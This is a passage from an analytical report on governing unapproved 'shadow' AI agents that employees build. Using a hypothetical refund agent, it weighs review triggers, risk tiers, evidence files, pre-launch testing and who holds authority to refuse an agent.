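- *Executive signals.* Leaders' enthusiasm for AI implied permission to experiment, even where the rules had not caught up.
- *Weak infrastructure.* Staff turned to outside tools because internal data sat in old, fragmented systems, including databases from the 1980s.
- *Gaps in governance.* Employees used approved technology on data they could legitimately see, but for purposes that nobody had assessed. Suppliers switched on new AI features, and some administrators installed tools without asking.
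- *Limited AI literacy.* Training rarely covered shadow AI, so staff had to judge for themselves what was acceptable.
- *Slow planning cycles.* Some organizations budgeted four or five years ahead, too slowly to pay for new tools when staff wanted them.

Most of these reasons match those in older research on shadow IT. The gaps in governance matter most for agents, because an agent can use a permitted platform and a legitimate login and still do something nobody has considered.

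Yet no participant reported a shadow agent. Several rejected the idea outright, and one said nobody was building agents "in the dark". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conclude that staff were mainly chatting with models, with a person involved at each step.

Senior staff may not be in a good position to know what agents employees run. A support manager, for example, may know that the team uses ChatGPT but not that one member has a script that runs overnight. The participants in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study included six executives and 12 senior managers, but only two people from architecture or IT operations and one from security and risk. The researchers chose senior staff for their ability to describe how the whole organization governs AI, and acknowledge that this choice may under-represent what happens on the front line.

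Some employees had built retrieval systems, which look up internal documents and pass them to a model. One interview participant said the organization learned of these systems only when their builders wanted to share them. The organization may therefore never learn of an agent that someone builds only for their own work.

Monitoring may not help much either. Participants described tools that detect visits to public AI services and uploads of company data. These tools can help find unapproved chatbots, but they might miss an agent that runs on an approved platform under an employee's login.

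The participants could also be right. Their organizations are heavily regulated, and some had disabled agent features in the software they bought. The sample is small, too. Netskope found employees running framework-built agents at 5.5% of organizations. If shadow agents were equally common at organizations like those in the study, the chance of finding none among 27 would be 0.945²⁷, or about 22%, even if every participant knew about every agent in their organization. The study is good evidence that unapproved chatbots were far more common than unapproved agents at these organizations, and weaker evidence that they had no unapproved agents.

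### The builder's decision rule

Much of this research describes people comparing the trouble of asking with the risk of not asking. A simple rule captures the comparison. A builder skips review when

*cost of waiting + cost of paperwork > chance of being found × penalty*

Suppose that the refund agent saves its builder 10 hours a month and that review takes two months, including time in the reviewers' queue. The builder loses 20 hours of savings by waiting. If the forms take another 8 hours, the builder loses 28 hours by asking. With a 20% chance of discovery, asking is the better choice only if the penalty would be as bad for the builder as losing more than 28 ÷ 0.2 = 140 hours. That is three and a half working weeks, and a mild reprimand is unlikely to feel that bad.

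Now suppose that the review takes two days and the forms take one hour. Over a two-day wait in a 30-day month, the employee loses about 40 minutes that the agent would have saved, so asking takes up about 1.7 hours in total. At the same 20% chance of discovery, a penalty of just over 8 hours is enough to outweigh that loss.

| | Two-month review | Two-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Savings lost while waiting | 20 hours | 0.7 hours |
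| Paperwork | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Total cost of asking | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Penalty needed at a 20% chance of discovery | 140 hours | About 8 hours |
| Chance of discovery needed if the penalty is worth 40 hours | 70% | About 4% |

The last row shows that a slower review requires more surveillance. If being caught sets the builder back the equivalent of one working week, the company with the two-month review has to find 70% of unapproved agents to make asking worthwhile, while the company with the two-day review has to find about 4%.

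The rule also implies that employees are most likely to skip review for their most useful agents. If an agent saves 40 hours a month, a two-month wait loses 80 hours, and the necessary penalty rises to 440 hours. If an agent saves only one hour a month, most of the time lost by asking goes to paperwork, so shorter forms would help more than a shorter queue.

The rule leaves out harm to other people. If the refund agent and an agent that summarizes meeting notes both save 10 hours a month, their builders lose the same amount by asking, even though the refund agent could cost the company far more money. A builder has a selfish reason to care about that difference only if it affects the penalty or the chance of being found out.

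The risk of refusal considerably increases the time a builder expects to lose by asking. Suppose the agent would be useful for a year after its review and the reviewer refuses one agent in four. The builder then expects to lose a quarter of 120 hours, or 30 hours, to refusal. Even with the two-day review, the total expected loss rises to about 32 hours, and the penalty must be about 158 hours. Reviewers have to be able to refuse, but they can reduce this loss by suggesting changes that would make an agent acceptable, such as a lower limit on refunds.

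The penalty depends on what the organization does when it finds an unapproved agent. If it shuts the agent down with a year of use left, the builder loses the 120 hours the agent would have saved, on top of any reprimand. If it only asks for the missing forms, the builder has to do the 8 hours of paperwork skipped at the start. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty in that case is 1.6 hours.

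A ban is the extreme case, because waiting never leads to approval and a builder who obeys gives up everything the agent would have saved. Haag and Eckhardt expect that blocking shadow IT will often lead employees to hide it, which would also lower the chance of discovery. Several CSIRO participants shared this fear and said that bans move AI use onto personal devices. However, the organization that blocked AI tools early was also the only one that reported no shadow AI. Its ban may have worked, or it may have hidden the remaining use from the person interviewed.

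There is stronger evidence that employees avoid asking because it is a burden than that the threat of punishment deters them. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, an online survey that recruited mainly through LinkedIn, found that the expected benefit to people's work, the effort involved and the views of those around them influenced their intention to use shadow IT, but factors related to sanctions did not.

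Severe punishment does seem to deter people. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* (Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues, 2021) asked future auditors about altering their working papers to hide a security problem, an offense that could end their careers. The threat of sanctions reduced their intention to do it. Sanctions may still fail to deter people from using unapproved software if the usual penalty is so mild and uncertain that they barely consider it. Few companies would end someone's career over an unregistered agent, so faster review is the more practical option.

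### Habit, ignorance and executive signals

The rule assumes that builders make a deliberate choice, know the policy and expect the organization to enforce it. All three assumptions can fail.

Employees who are used to working without approval don't stop to decide whether to ask for it. One CSIRO participant said that staff were already using ChatGPT when the organization introduced its policies, and that "the inertia of that has continued". Unapproved use also persisted after organizations offered official tools. Under the rule, owners of existing agents should be easier to persuade than new builders. If they can keep an agent running during the review, they lose no savings by waiting, and a penalty of only 40 hours is enough to justify the 8 hours of forms. But someone whose agent has worked for six months has no particular reason to reconsider, and may not notice that the process has become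 faster unless someone contacts them.

Some employees do not ask for approval because they do not know the policy. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of employees who violate IT standards do not know it. They also report that four of the nine organizations studied by Silic and Back had no IT policy covering shadow IT. In Okta's survey, however, only 6% of the workers who used unapproved AI tools said they had not known they needed approval.

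The two percentages conflict less than they appear to. An employee may know that a new AI tool needs approval without realizing that an agent built inside an approved tool needs it too. Okta had also just asked its respondents about using tools without explicit approval, which made it harder for them to claim they didn't know approval was needed.

A shorter review or a harsher penalty makes no difference to employees who don't know that a review is required. Some organizations in the CSIRO study displayed warnings on screen before staff used AI tools. A similar notice when an employee connects an agent to live data would reach people who have never opened the policy.

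Executives can weaken an approval rule by encouraging employees to use AI. In the CSIRO interviews, staff took leaders' interest in AI as encouragement to experiment. A target for AI adoption, such as Amazon's, makes the encouragement explicit. It also gives employees more to lose by waiting two months for approval, because someone whose manager counts AI use may lose standing as well as the 20 hours of work the agent would have saved. They may also doubt that the company would punish them for doing what its leaders asked.

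A culture of self-reliance can also lead employees to use technology without approval. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* reports that a self-service business culture outweighed both security awareness and a strong IT policy in the German executives' decisions about using shadow IT. The Italian executives behaved as the researchers had predicted.

Pressure from a direct superior is harder still to resist. In another of Siponen and Vance's stories, a new employee leaves her workstation logged in, against company policy, because her manager told her to. Even the future auditors in the study by Trinkle and colleagues, who risked losing their profession, might excuse a violation by saying a supervisor had pressured them. If the head of support asks for the refund agent by Friday, the employee who builds it can blame the deadline and the boss, and even a two-day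 review will look like an obstacle if it starts on Thursday.

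## What triggers a review, and why buying rules miss agents built in-house

A faster review helps only if something triggers it. For most business software, the trigger is a purchase, which is dependable because an employee cannot complete it alone. The supplier wants a signed contract and payment, and the people who sign and pay can wait until the reviewers have finished. An employee who builds an agent may not need anything from these people.

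### A software purchase, step by step

Suppose the retailer wants to buy a finished refund agent for $30,000 a year from a supplier it has never used, and it follows GitLab's buying rules. GitLab makes tools for software developers and publishes much of its staff handbook. At that price, it requires bids from two suppliers. The employee then submits a request with the proposed contract. Procurement staff check the paperwork, finance staff check the budget, and the IT department reads the supplier's answers to a questionnaire about the software. GitLab allows two days for each check.

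Legal, security and privacy reviews follow in parallel. Agreeing terms with a new supplier takes GitLab's lawyers one to three weeks or more. The security team needs 4 to 14 days, but it can start only when the supplier has returned a security questionnaire and supporting documents, which often takes another week or two. The privacy team also needs 4 to 14 days and may require a separate agreement on personal data. After the final approvals, an authorized person must sign the contract before work can begin. Access to GitLab's own systems is handled separately under its *Access Management Policy*, which requires someone to approve an access request before anyone makes the change.

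A process designed for large contracts could miss cheap software, so GitLab has a separate process for programs that only one employee will use. Under its *Individual Use Software* rules, the employee's manager, the security team and the privacy team still review the request, which may take several weeks. Procurement then issues a single-use virtual payment card for the approved price.

Other organizations arrange the steps differently. Mattermost's *How to submit a purchase request* puts budget and IT approval before legal and security review. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Software Request SLA* requires a college's president to review software requests above $50,000 and the governing board to review purchases above $250,000. IT staff check security and personal data before the purchase.

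Much of a purchasing review concerns the supplier. GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management* program, part of its purchasing process, checks the security of data that GitLab shares with outside parties. Reviewers could complete every form for a bought agent without deciding how large a refund it may pay. But the purchase at least brings the agent to the attention of people who can ask about that limit.

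### The same agent, built in-house

Now suppose the support employee builds the refund agent instead. The retailer already has a contract with a cloud provider that resells language models. The support team has a working language-model API key from an earlier chatbot project, and the employee can already read tickets and issue refunds.

| Step in a purchase | Why it never starts |
|---|---|
| Request and supplier questionnaires | There is no new supplier |
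| Legal terms | The existing cloud contract covers the use of models |
| Security and privacy reviews | The retailer reviewed the cloud provider when it first became a customer |
| Budget approval | The model's charges are a small addition to an existing bill |
| Signature | There is nothing to sign |
| Access request | The agent uses the employee's own login |

Skipping some of these steps does no harm. A second questionnaire would probably get the same answers from the cloud provider. But the earlier reviewers may have approved the provider for drafting marketing copy, and nobody has considered the refunds or whether the provider should receive complaints that contain customers' addresses and bank details.

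An employee who builds an agent on a low-code platform can bypass the same steps. BetterCloud, a software-management vendor, points out in *AI agents are the new shadow IT (and they’re harder to see)* (2026) that discovery tools for shadow IT look for new suppliers and card payments. An agent built inside an approved platform involves neither, and people trust it because they trust the platform.

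Companies are also choosing to build software that they would once have bought. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The share was 41% in technology companies, 39% in healthcare and 17% in the public and social sector, although some of these groups were small (47 people in healthcare). It was nearly half among the 92 respondents whose organizations gained most from AI.

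The survey does not measure how much unreviewed software this produced. A respondent would give the same answer for one abandoned purchase as for fifty, and the replacement might be an ordinary reporting page with no model in it. McKinsey also asked this question only of people whose organizations regularly use AI. Still, a company that abandons a purchase also skips the purchase review, so it needs another trigger if it wants the replacement reviewed.

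Retool, which sells a platform for building internal tools, describes one of its customers in *The build vs. buy shift*. ClickUp, which makes productivity software, considered several AI suppliers for its sales and marketing operations, then built six AI tools itself. It connected them to customer records in Salesforce, support tickets in Zendesk and business data in Snowflake, and saved $200,000 a year on automation software. Under rules like GitLab's, each outside supplier would have had to answer a security questionnaire before its product could access that data.

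In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 47% of organizations combined off-the-shelf agents with custom-built components. A purchase review may cover the off-the-shelf agent but miss a custom component added later, such as a tool that issues refunds.

Executives seem to recognize the problem. In July, EY (2026) reported that 93% of senior leaders at organizations investing in AI said employees need a proper governance framework before they can safely build internal software with AI. That is easy to agree with, and even a good framework has no effect on an agent that never reaches a reviewer.

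### When a supplier adds the agent later

A purchase review can also miss an agent because the product changes after the review. *Salesforce to Auto-Enable Agentforce in Winter '27* (Semjonova) describes Salesforce's plan to switch on Agentforce, its platform for building agents, for existing customers from early September 2026. If a customer already uses Salesforce's generative AI, its administrators can start building agents immediately, while other employees need special permission. No agent starts running by itself, but administrators no longer have to decide whether to turn the platform on. Salesforce charges nothing extra for the change, so no purchase triggers a review.

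Customers may also get little time to react. On April 22, 2026, Google announced in *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* that its assistant, Gemini, would draw on employees' email, chats, calendars and files, and that administrators could restrict which of these sources it used. According to TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch*, the feature went live within one to three days, while switching off a source could take up to 48 hours. Gemini could therefore have started using a source even if an administrator switched it off on the day of the announcement.

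The retailer's ticket system could change in the same way. A customer of Zendesk, which sells such systems, posted a complaint titled *Stop switching AI features on without us asking* on the company's community forum in April 2026. The complaint was about AI ticket summaries that the customer had already rejected.

A new connection between two approved products creates a similar gap, because a company may have reviewed both without considering what an agent could do with the two together. On December 2, Salesforce (2026) and OpenAI announced a connection that lets employees update Salesforce records from ChatGPT and lets OpenAI's agents work around the clock with live Salesforce data. Existing Salesforce permissions still limit which records an agent can change, but administrators set them for people, who make changes one at a time during working hours.

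TechTarget describes a large broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities, whose staff spent months agreeing on a list of phrases that a system should flag in employees' emails. The firm then added a language-processing platform with a feature that flagged related language not on the list. The system produced millions of alerts, far more than the staff could review, and the firm shut it down.

A contract can let a supplier's new feature trigger a review. TechTarget suggests requiring suppliers to give notice before they materially change AI functions and to get approval before they introduce certain kinds of AI functions. Someone at the customer has to receive the notice and be able to start a review. Otherwise the feature may wait until the next scheduled review. GitLab, for example, requires a full privacy review of an existing supplier only every 24 months.

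Some suppliers require customers to act before they can use agents. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, is one example. Its *Review AI Features and Enable Agents* says customers can enable its agents only after opting in to a new agreement. This gives the customer's lawyers a reason to review the agreement, which merits a careful read because it also has customers contribute data to Workday's AI by default.

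### Identities and model gateways

An organization that cannot rely on purchases to trigger a review needs another event that happens before live use and that builders cannot easily avoid. Whoever controls that event must wait for the reviewer's decision before letting the agent go ahead. For example, if the IT department issues an account within a minute to anyone who asks, it has a record of the agent, but nobody has reviewed it.

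An organization could require a review when an agent gets its own identity. SecurityBrief UK reports that agent workflows on GitLab's platform run under a service account, an account with limited rights that belongs to a program instead of a person. Only users with the Maintainer role or higher can enable these workflows. This trigger covers agents that run on a schedule or serve a whole team, because they should not depend on one employee's login.

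A review triggered by account requests misses agents that use a person's login, which Baron's survey showed to be common. The retailer could close much of this gap by having its ticket and payment systems reject automated requests that use a personal login. The builder would then have to request an account, wait for it and store its credential safely. The team that issues accounts should be responsible for the process, but it cannot judge whether an agent should issue refunds. The head of support and the payments team have to decide that before the account is issued.

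An organization can catch an agent earlier with a model gateway, a server through which its programs send requests to language models. The organization keeps its suppliers' keys there and gives each project a separate key for the gateway. Even a prototype needs a model, so a request for a key can reveal an agent before it has touched any real data. The builder has to fill in a short form and change one setting.

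But an agent can reach a model in other ways. Canale and Soulis list several, including cloud platforms that resell models, services that offer many suppliers' models through one connection, and models that run entirely on the employee's computer. Users of most agents can switch between these routes by changing a single setting. A low-code platform may also connect to the model directly instead of going through the retailer's gateway.

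A shared key creates a simpler gap. If the support team's chatbot already has a key, the refund agent can use it, and its requests will look like extra chatbot traffic. Each agent therefore needs its own key. The team that runs the gateway has to enforce this and also find and cancel older keys that bypass the gateway.

The gateway is a poor place for a full review because the agent may be an experiment that its builder will abandon the same day. The gateway team could instead immediately issue a key for use with invented data, record who owns the agent, and let the key expire after 30 days unless the owner renews it. The retailer would then know about the agent before there was anything dangerous to review.

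### Connectors and release pipelines

Granting a connector is closer to the point where an agent can do harm. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* explains that MCP, the common standard for connectors, concentrates an agent's authority at one boundary, where the agent calls tools and reaches data. A reviewer who controls that boundary can see which data the agent requests and what it could change.

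In ServiceNow's product for controlling connectors, a reviewer called an AI steward sees every tool a connector offers and chooses which ones to enable. The software blocks agents from calling tools that are not enabled. When a supplier later adds a tool to a connector, the addition triggers a review only if the organization has set new tools to wait for the steward. Otherwise, the new tool starts working automatically.

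That choice is becoming more important. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that tools that can change something, rather than only read, accounted for 27% of tool use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

Connector approval misses agents that reach a system some other way. A script can call the ticket system directly, and an agent that controls a web browser can click through the system's pages as an employee would. Developers can also install connectors on their own computers. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one, and some of these connectors were not in the central inventory. If the retailer approves the ticket connector once for everybody, the second agent to use it will not trigger a review, so the approval has to name the agent as well as the connector.

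Builders may have to wait for approval each time they connect an agent to a new system or data source, which is a bigger burden than getting a model key. The owner of that system or data should decide whether to allow the connection, and a security team should run the software that enforces the decision. GitLab's corporate AI security team has a separate request type for MCP connector reviews, so builders there at least know where to ask.

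Software teams already have a checkpoint in the release pipeline, the automatic steps that test a program and put it into use. GitLab (2026) recommends rules on who must approve a code change, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and scans that block the change until it passes. This adds little work for engineers. The same checks apply to later changes to the agent, such as a new tool or a different model, if the team keeps the agent's instructions and settings with its code.

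Personal scripts and low-code agents never enter the pipeline, and a pilot can run on real tickets for weeks before it does. Reviewers may also look at the wrong things. Borah (2026), writing for a vendor of agent security software, argues in *Shadow AI Agents* that security teams examine code, infrastructure and access rights but do not yet routinely examine prompts and tool definitions. One sentence in the refund agent's prompt may determine who gets money. The engineering team can own the pipeline, but the rule has to send such prompt changes to someone who understands refunds.

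### Spending limits and self-registration

Finance departments already track AI costs. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had constrained their organizations' use of AI, Tinkoff and colleagues report. SecurityBrief UK describes monthly caps on agent spending in GitLab's product, with separate limits for individual users. The finance department can require a review before raising the cap for someone who reaches it, a rule most builders would never notice.

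An agent's running costs have little to do with the harm it can cause. Suppose the refund agent handles 3,000 tickets a month at a model cost of 2 cents each and pays a $20 refund on half of them. The model costs $60 a month, and the refunds come to $30,000. The agent would have to handle 25,000 tickets and pay out $250,000 in a month to reach a $500 monthly threshold for running costs. A spending threshold is useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but it comes too late to trigger a prior review, because the agent has to run before it can spend anything.

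Self-registration can cover any kind of agent, and a script, a browser agent or a model on a laptop is as easy to register as a large service. It works only if employees know about the rule, recognize that it applies and decide to follow it, and many do not. The form takes little time, but an employee who fills it in may then have to wait while one who skipped it is already using an agent.

Under GitLab's rules, it can be hard for a builder to tell whether to register an agent. The *Architecture Review Board (ARB)* has authority over custom-built software, AI tools, new connections between systems, and trials that need production data. This would cover the refund agent before it handles its first real ticket. But the board has no authority over routine access or minor configuration changes, and a review starts only when a team requests one. Someone who configures an agent on an approved platform,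 using access they already have, could reasonably conclude that they don't need to request a review.

GitLab's *Guiding Principles* for internal AI could strengthen that impression. They encourage employees to create AI workflows without waiting for a central team and warn that requiring committee approval for every use creates bottlenecks, but they also call for clear limits on data and decisions. The two documents are compatible if builders can easily tell which agents go to the board. A short list of examples would help them do that more than another principle would.

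An AI governance team should run registration and answer the requests. It can give builders a reason to register by issuing the model key and the connector through the same form. On a low-code platform, registration doesn't have to depend on the builder. BetterCloud recommends treating the creation of an agent as a governance event, and a platform that records new agents could automatically report each one to the governance team.

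### Stopping the refund agent before live use

The triggers occur at different points in the refund agent's history. The table covers a case where the employee builds the agent as a script, starts with made-up tickets, and uses a personal login until the agent goes into production.

| Trigger | When it first occurs | Is it early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | The employee requests a key for the prototype | Yes, but the agent has no tools to review yet |
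| Connector | The employee asks to connect real tickets, and later the refund tool | Yes, both times |
| Self-registration | The employee fills in the form | Only if they do so before connecting real tickets |
| Own identity | The agent starts running unattended | No, because it has already used the employee's login |
| Release pipeline | The team prepares the production release | No, because the pilot used real tickets |
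| Spending threshold | The bill grows large enough | No |

The connector is the best main trigger for a review. The retailer should withhold access to real tickets until a reviewer has approved this agent, and withhold the refund tool until the reviewer has approved that too. For its own agents, GitLab is testing a suitable control that lets administrators set each tool to run freely, ask a person every time or stay blocked. The retailer would keep the refund tool blocked until the review was finished, because setting it to ask would leave the decision to whoever clicks "approve" on each payment.

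The connector should be paired with the identity rule, because a script could otherwise bypass it by using the employee's login. If the ticket and payment systems reject automated requests from personal accounts, the agent must have its own identity before the pilot, while there is still time to review it first. The gateway adds an early warning. One registration form can cover all three, so the employee asks once and the reviewer sees the model, the data and the planned tools together. The pipeline and a spending cap remain useful after launch, when the agent changes or misbehaves.

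This combination also works for a low-code agent, which may never use the gateway, as long as the platform's administrators control its connectors. It also stops a script that uses a model account the employee pays for personally, because the script still needs access to the ticket system.

One of the two routes still open to the employee is to export old tickets to a spreadsheet and run the agent on the file. That counts as real use, but neither the connector nor the identity rule would detect it. The gateway might detect it if the agent used one of the company's models and the key was valid only for invented data, but someone would have to check what the agent was sending. Limiting who can export tickets in bulk would be simpler.

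The other route is an agent that controls the employee's browser. The ticket system may not be able to distinguish the agent's clicks from the employee's. The retailer may not be able to stop such an agent from reading tickets, but it can make unattended refunds much harder by requiring the employee to confirm each refund on a phone.

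## Reviewing an agent: what to check, who decides and how fast

When the support employee asks to connect the refund agent to real tickets, the retailer must decide how closely to examine the agent, what evidence to ask for, who can refuse and how soon the employee gets an answer. Published guidance on agents covers risks and evidence well but contains much less about refusals and deadlines.

### Singapore's framework

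IMDA launched its framework in January 2026 as guidance for organizations that build or buy agents. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and giving users the information and training they need. The first part matters most to a reviewer because it lists what makes one agent riskier than another.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone can undo the changes. The likelihood depends on how freely the agent plans its own steps, how complex the task is, and whether the agent is exposed to outside material that could contain a prompt injection. The refund agent is risky by most of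 these measures, since it handles customers' details, pays out money and reads text written by strangers. Its task is fairly simple, though, and the retailer can make mistakes less likely by having it follow a fixed procedure for each type of complaint.

Once an organization has set such limits, IMDA expects it to judge whether the remaining ("residual") risk is tolerable. Version 1.0 of the framework does not set thresholds for this judgment or name who should make it. Its advice on accountability starts after the organization has given the "green light". IMDA updated the framework on May 20. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds advice on choosing controls for each category of risk and on managing changes so that a small modification does not cause larger problems elsewhere.

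### Sorting agents into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of agents that receive the same depth of review because they could do similar harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a method for scoring agents that organizations build themselves. The assessor gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data, its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions and how widely a failure could spread (its "blast radius"). An agent goes into the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or if a person only observes it as it runs. It may then need third-party validation, continuous monitoring and board approval.

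The method also averages the twelve scores, but in practice the highest score alone decides the tier. An agent is in the lowest tier only if every score is 1, so a single 2 moves it to the middle tier. Liu and colleagues want to prevent many low scores from hiding one serious danger. In their example, a system that only advises people averages 1.42 but belongs in the top tier because it may read regulated medical or financial data.

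The drawback is that hardly any agents end up in the lowest tier. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and put four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Even an autocomplete tool for programmers, whose suggestions do nothing until the programmer accepts them, is in the middle tier. More dimensions make this worse. If agents had an independent 10% chance of a top score on each of twelve dimensions, 72% of them would be in the top tier, compared with 34% if there were four dimensions. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true shares would be lower, but each dimension a company adds to its form still gives agents another way into the top tier.

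Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores also depend on who assigns them, and one of their own examples illustrates the problem. Their scoring guide gives 3 points for full authority to execute transactions, but they give their typical transaction agent, a refund agent, 1 point for authority and place it in the middle tier. It belongs in the top tier according to the guide.

Microsoft sorts agents largely by the tool used to build them and how widely their makers share them. This takes little paperwork because the platform already has the information. It also leaves knowledge-only assistants unreviewed, whereas Liu and colleagues would place them in their middle tier.

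The retailer could manage with four questions:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data can it reach? | Public or invented | Internal documents | Personal data |
| What can it do? | Read and draft | Change internal records | Pay money, change access rights or contact outsiders |
| How hard is a mistake to undo? | Takes minutes | Takes hours of work | Impossible, or depends on someone outside |
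| Who is affected? | Its builder | One team | Customers or most of the staff |

If the worst answer decided the tier, an agent that only summarizes complaints would get the same review as the refund agent, because both read customers' data. The retailer can avoid this by using each "high" answer to decide who reviews the agent. Personal data would bring in the privacy team, and the power to pay money would bring in the payments team. The summarizer would then need one specialist and the refund agent several. Each serious risk would still be reviewed, whereas averaging the answers could hide it.

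Tiers can also apply to single actions instead of whole agents, as with Dayos's IT agent. Even its lowest tier, which includes automatic password resets, gets biweekly audits, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Under such tiers, the refund agent could look up orders freely, ask a supervisor about refunds above $50 and have no access to bank details. The riskiest of these actions still determines how deep the review must be, because someone must check that the limits hold.

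### The review file

The review file is the evidence that the builder gives the reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template that the builder completes before deployment and again whenever the agent's authority changes, with evidence for every answer. For permissions, the file must identify who delegated each power to the agent and show that the agent has no more authority than that person. If the builder writes that a refund agent cannot change bank details, the reviewer should ask for a record of the payment system rejecting an attempt.

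A low-risk agent needs much less evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends increasing the evidence with the risk, up to formal safety analysis and independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail, for uses such as clinical AI. For the retailer, the difference might look like this:

| Evidence | Agent that summarizes meeting notes | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Its builder | The head of support, with a deputy |
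| Purpose | One sentence | The complaints it may settle and those it must pass to a person |
| Permissions | Read access to one folder | Every tool, its limits and who granted it |
| Test results | A few sample summaries | Hundreds of invented tickets, including attempts to trick it |
| Logs | The platform's standard record | Every ticket read, tool called and refund paid, and who approved it |
| Way to stop it | The builder switches it off | Support and payments staff can each block refunds within minutes |

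The refund agent needs a deputy owner because customers will still depend on it if its owner leaves. When employees leave Microsoft, the company deletes their personal agents. That works for a meeting summarizer, but deleting the refund agent would leave the retailer's customers waiting for refunds.

The people who would notice a problem must be able to stop the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving the people who oversee agents the authority to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions, as well as to approve. If an agent can start other agents, stopping it must also stop them, or they may keep running unnoticed. For the refund agent, the file should also explain how the retailer will correct wrong payments.

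Reviewers should also check how the agent asks for approval while it runs. Rajah & Tann report that Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain English before its users approve them. It also asks again about commands that its monitoring flags as suspicious, even if the user approved them in advance. A request that reads only "approve refund 4417?" gives a supervisor little to judge. Adding the complaint, the price and the customer's earlier refunds would let the supervisor catch mistakes.

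The approval should identify what the reviewers examined. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate that ties the evidence to one version of the agent and to a defined set of permitted actions, subject areas and rules. The retailer could get much of the benefit by recording the agent's model version, instructions and tools. Anyone could then check whether the agent in use is the one the reviewers approved.

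### Testing before real tickets

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows policy, asks for approval when it should, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. The tests should cover each step as well as the final result, because the refund agent could pay the right amount after opening the wrong customer's account. Testers should also run each case several times, since the same ticket can lead to different actions.

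An agent that handles *n* test tickets without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 flawless tickets, the rate could be as high as 1%, or 30 mistakes a month for a refund agent that handles 3,000 tickets a month. To lower that upper limit to three mistakes, the retailer would need 3,000 flawless tests. The calculation assumes that the test tickets resemble the real ones, but a dishonest customer will try to write a ticket that nobody thought to test.

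Builders can also mislead themselves by adjusting an agent until it passes a particular set of tests. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to guard against this. Testers first find the cheapest arrangement of human oversight that meets the organization's requirements for reliability and risk. They then test that arrangement, unchanged, on cases they have held back. The result covers the agent and its supervisors together, and includes the cost of supervision.

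The time spent on supervision can determine whether the agent is worth having. If a supervisor spends two minutes on each of 300 refunds a month, supervision takes 10 hours, as much time as the agent saved its builder in the earlier example. Dropping the supervision would restore the savings, but the reviewers would then have to be satisfied that the agent is accurate enough without it.

Old complaints would make the most realistic tests, but running the agent on them already counts as real use. IMDA also recognizes that making tests realistic can mean giving an agent access too early. Support staff who handle complaints could instead invent some with the same mix of problems, spelling mistakes and missing order numbers. Anything that can't be tested this way has to wait for a limited pilot that the reviewers have approved.

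### Who may refuse and who accepts the remaining risk

The template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires signatures from a responsible officer and the engineering owner, and from a council if any item is in the highest tier. For the refund agent, the retailer could divide the decisions like this:

- The security reviewer may refuse the agent over its credentials or its exposure to prompt injection.
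- The privacy reviewer may refuse its use of customers' data.
- The payments team may refuse the refund tool or lower its limits.
- The head of support accepts the remaining risk, because support will have to answer for wrong refunds.

The builder should hold none of these roles for their own agent, just as banks have someone other than a model's developers validate it. The head of support also has an interest in launching the agent, so the organization should limit how much risk that person can accept alone. With a cap of $50 per refund, the worst case is still a loss of $150,000 a month, if the agent pays the maximum on all 3,000 tickets. A daily limit of $1,500 on total refunds would reduce that to $45,000 and still leave room for the $1,000 a day the agent should normally pay. If $45,000 is more than the head of support may put at risk, the finance chief should decide.

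A reviewer can also approve an agent with fewer powers than the builder requested. *CAGE-1* (2026) distinguishes five levels of readiness, from an agent confined to a test environment to one that carries out whole workflows under continuous monitoring. At Level 2, the agent prepares actions for a person to approve, and at Level 3 it carries out limited actions by itself. The retailer's reviewers could refuse the refund agent at Level 3 but accept it at Level 2. *CAGE-1* suggests most companies begin at Level 1 or 2.

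Reviewers and builders will sometimes disagree. IMDA makes senior leaders responsible for setting up a way to escalate problems, but the retailer still has to choose who decides and by when. It could have the chief operating officer hear both sides within two working days and record the reasons for the decision, while the agent stays switched off. The chief operating officer could overrule a reviewer's judgment that refunds of $50 are too risky, but not a finding that the agent would break privacy law. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the case should also go to the chief operating officer, because approving the agent by default would reward reviewers for ignoring difficult cases.

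Agents with very broad tasks are the hardest to decide on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do, and no such list exists for a general-purpose agent. Many of these agents therefore never get past the experimental stage. Organizations usually respond by limiting the agent's actions to ones the assessors can describe. They could also approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or let it build up a record as an apprentice would. But an employer can't discipline an agent as it could an apprentice, so a person still has to answer for the results.

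### The case against central approval

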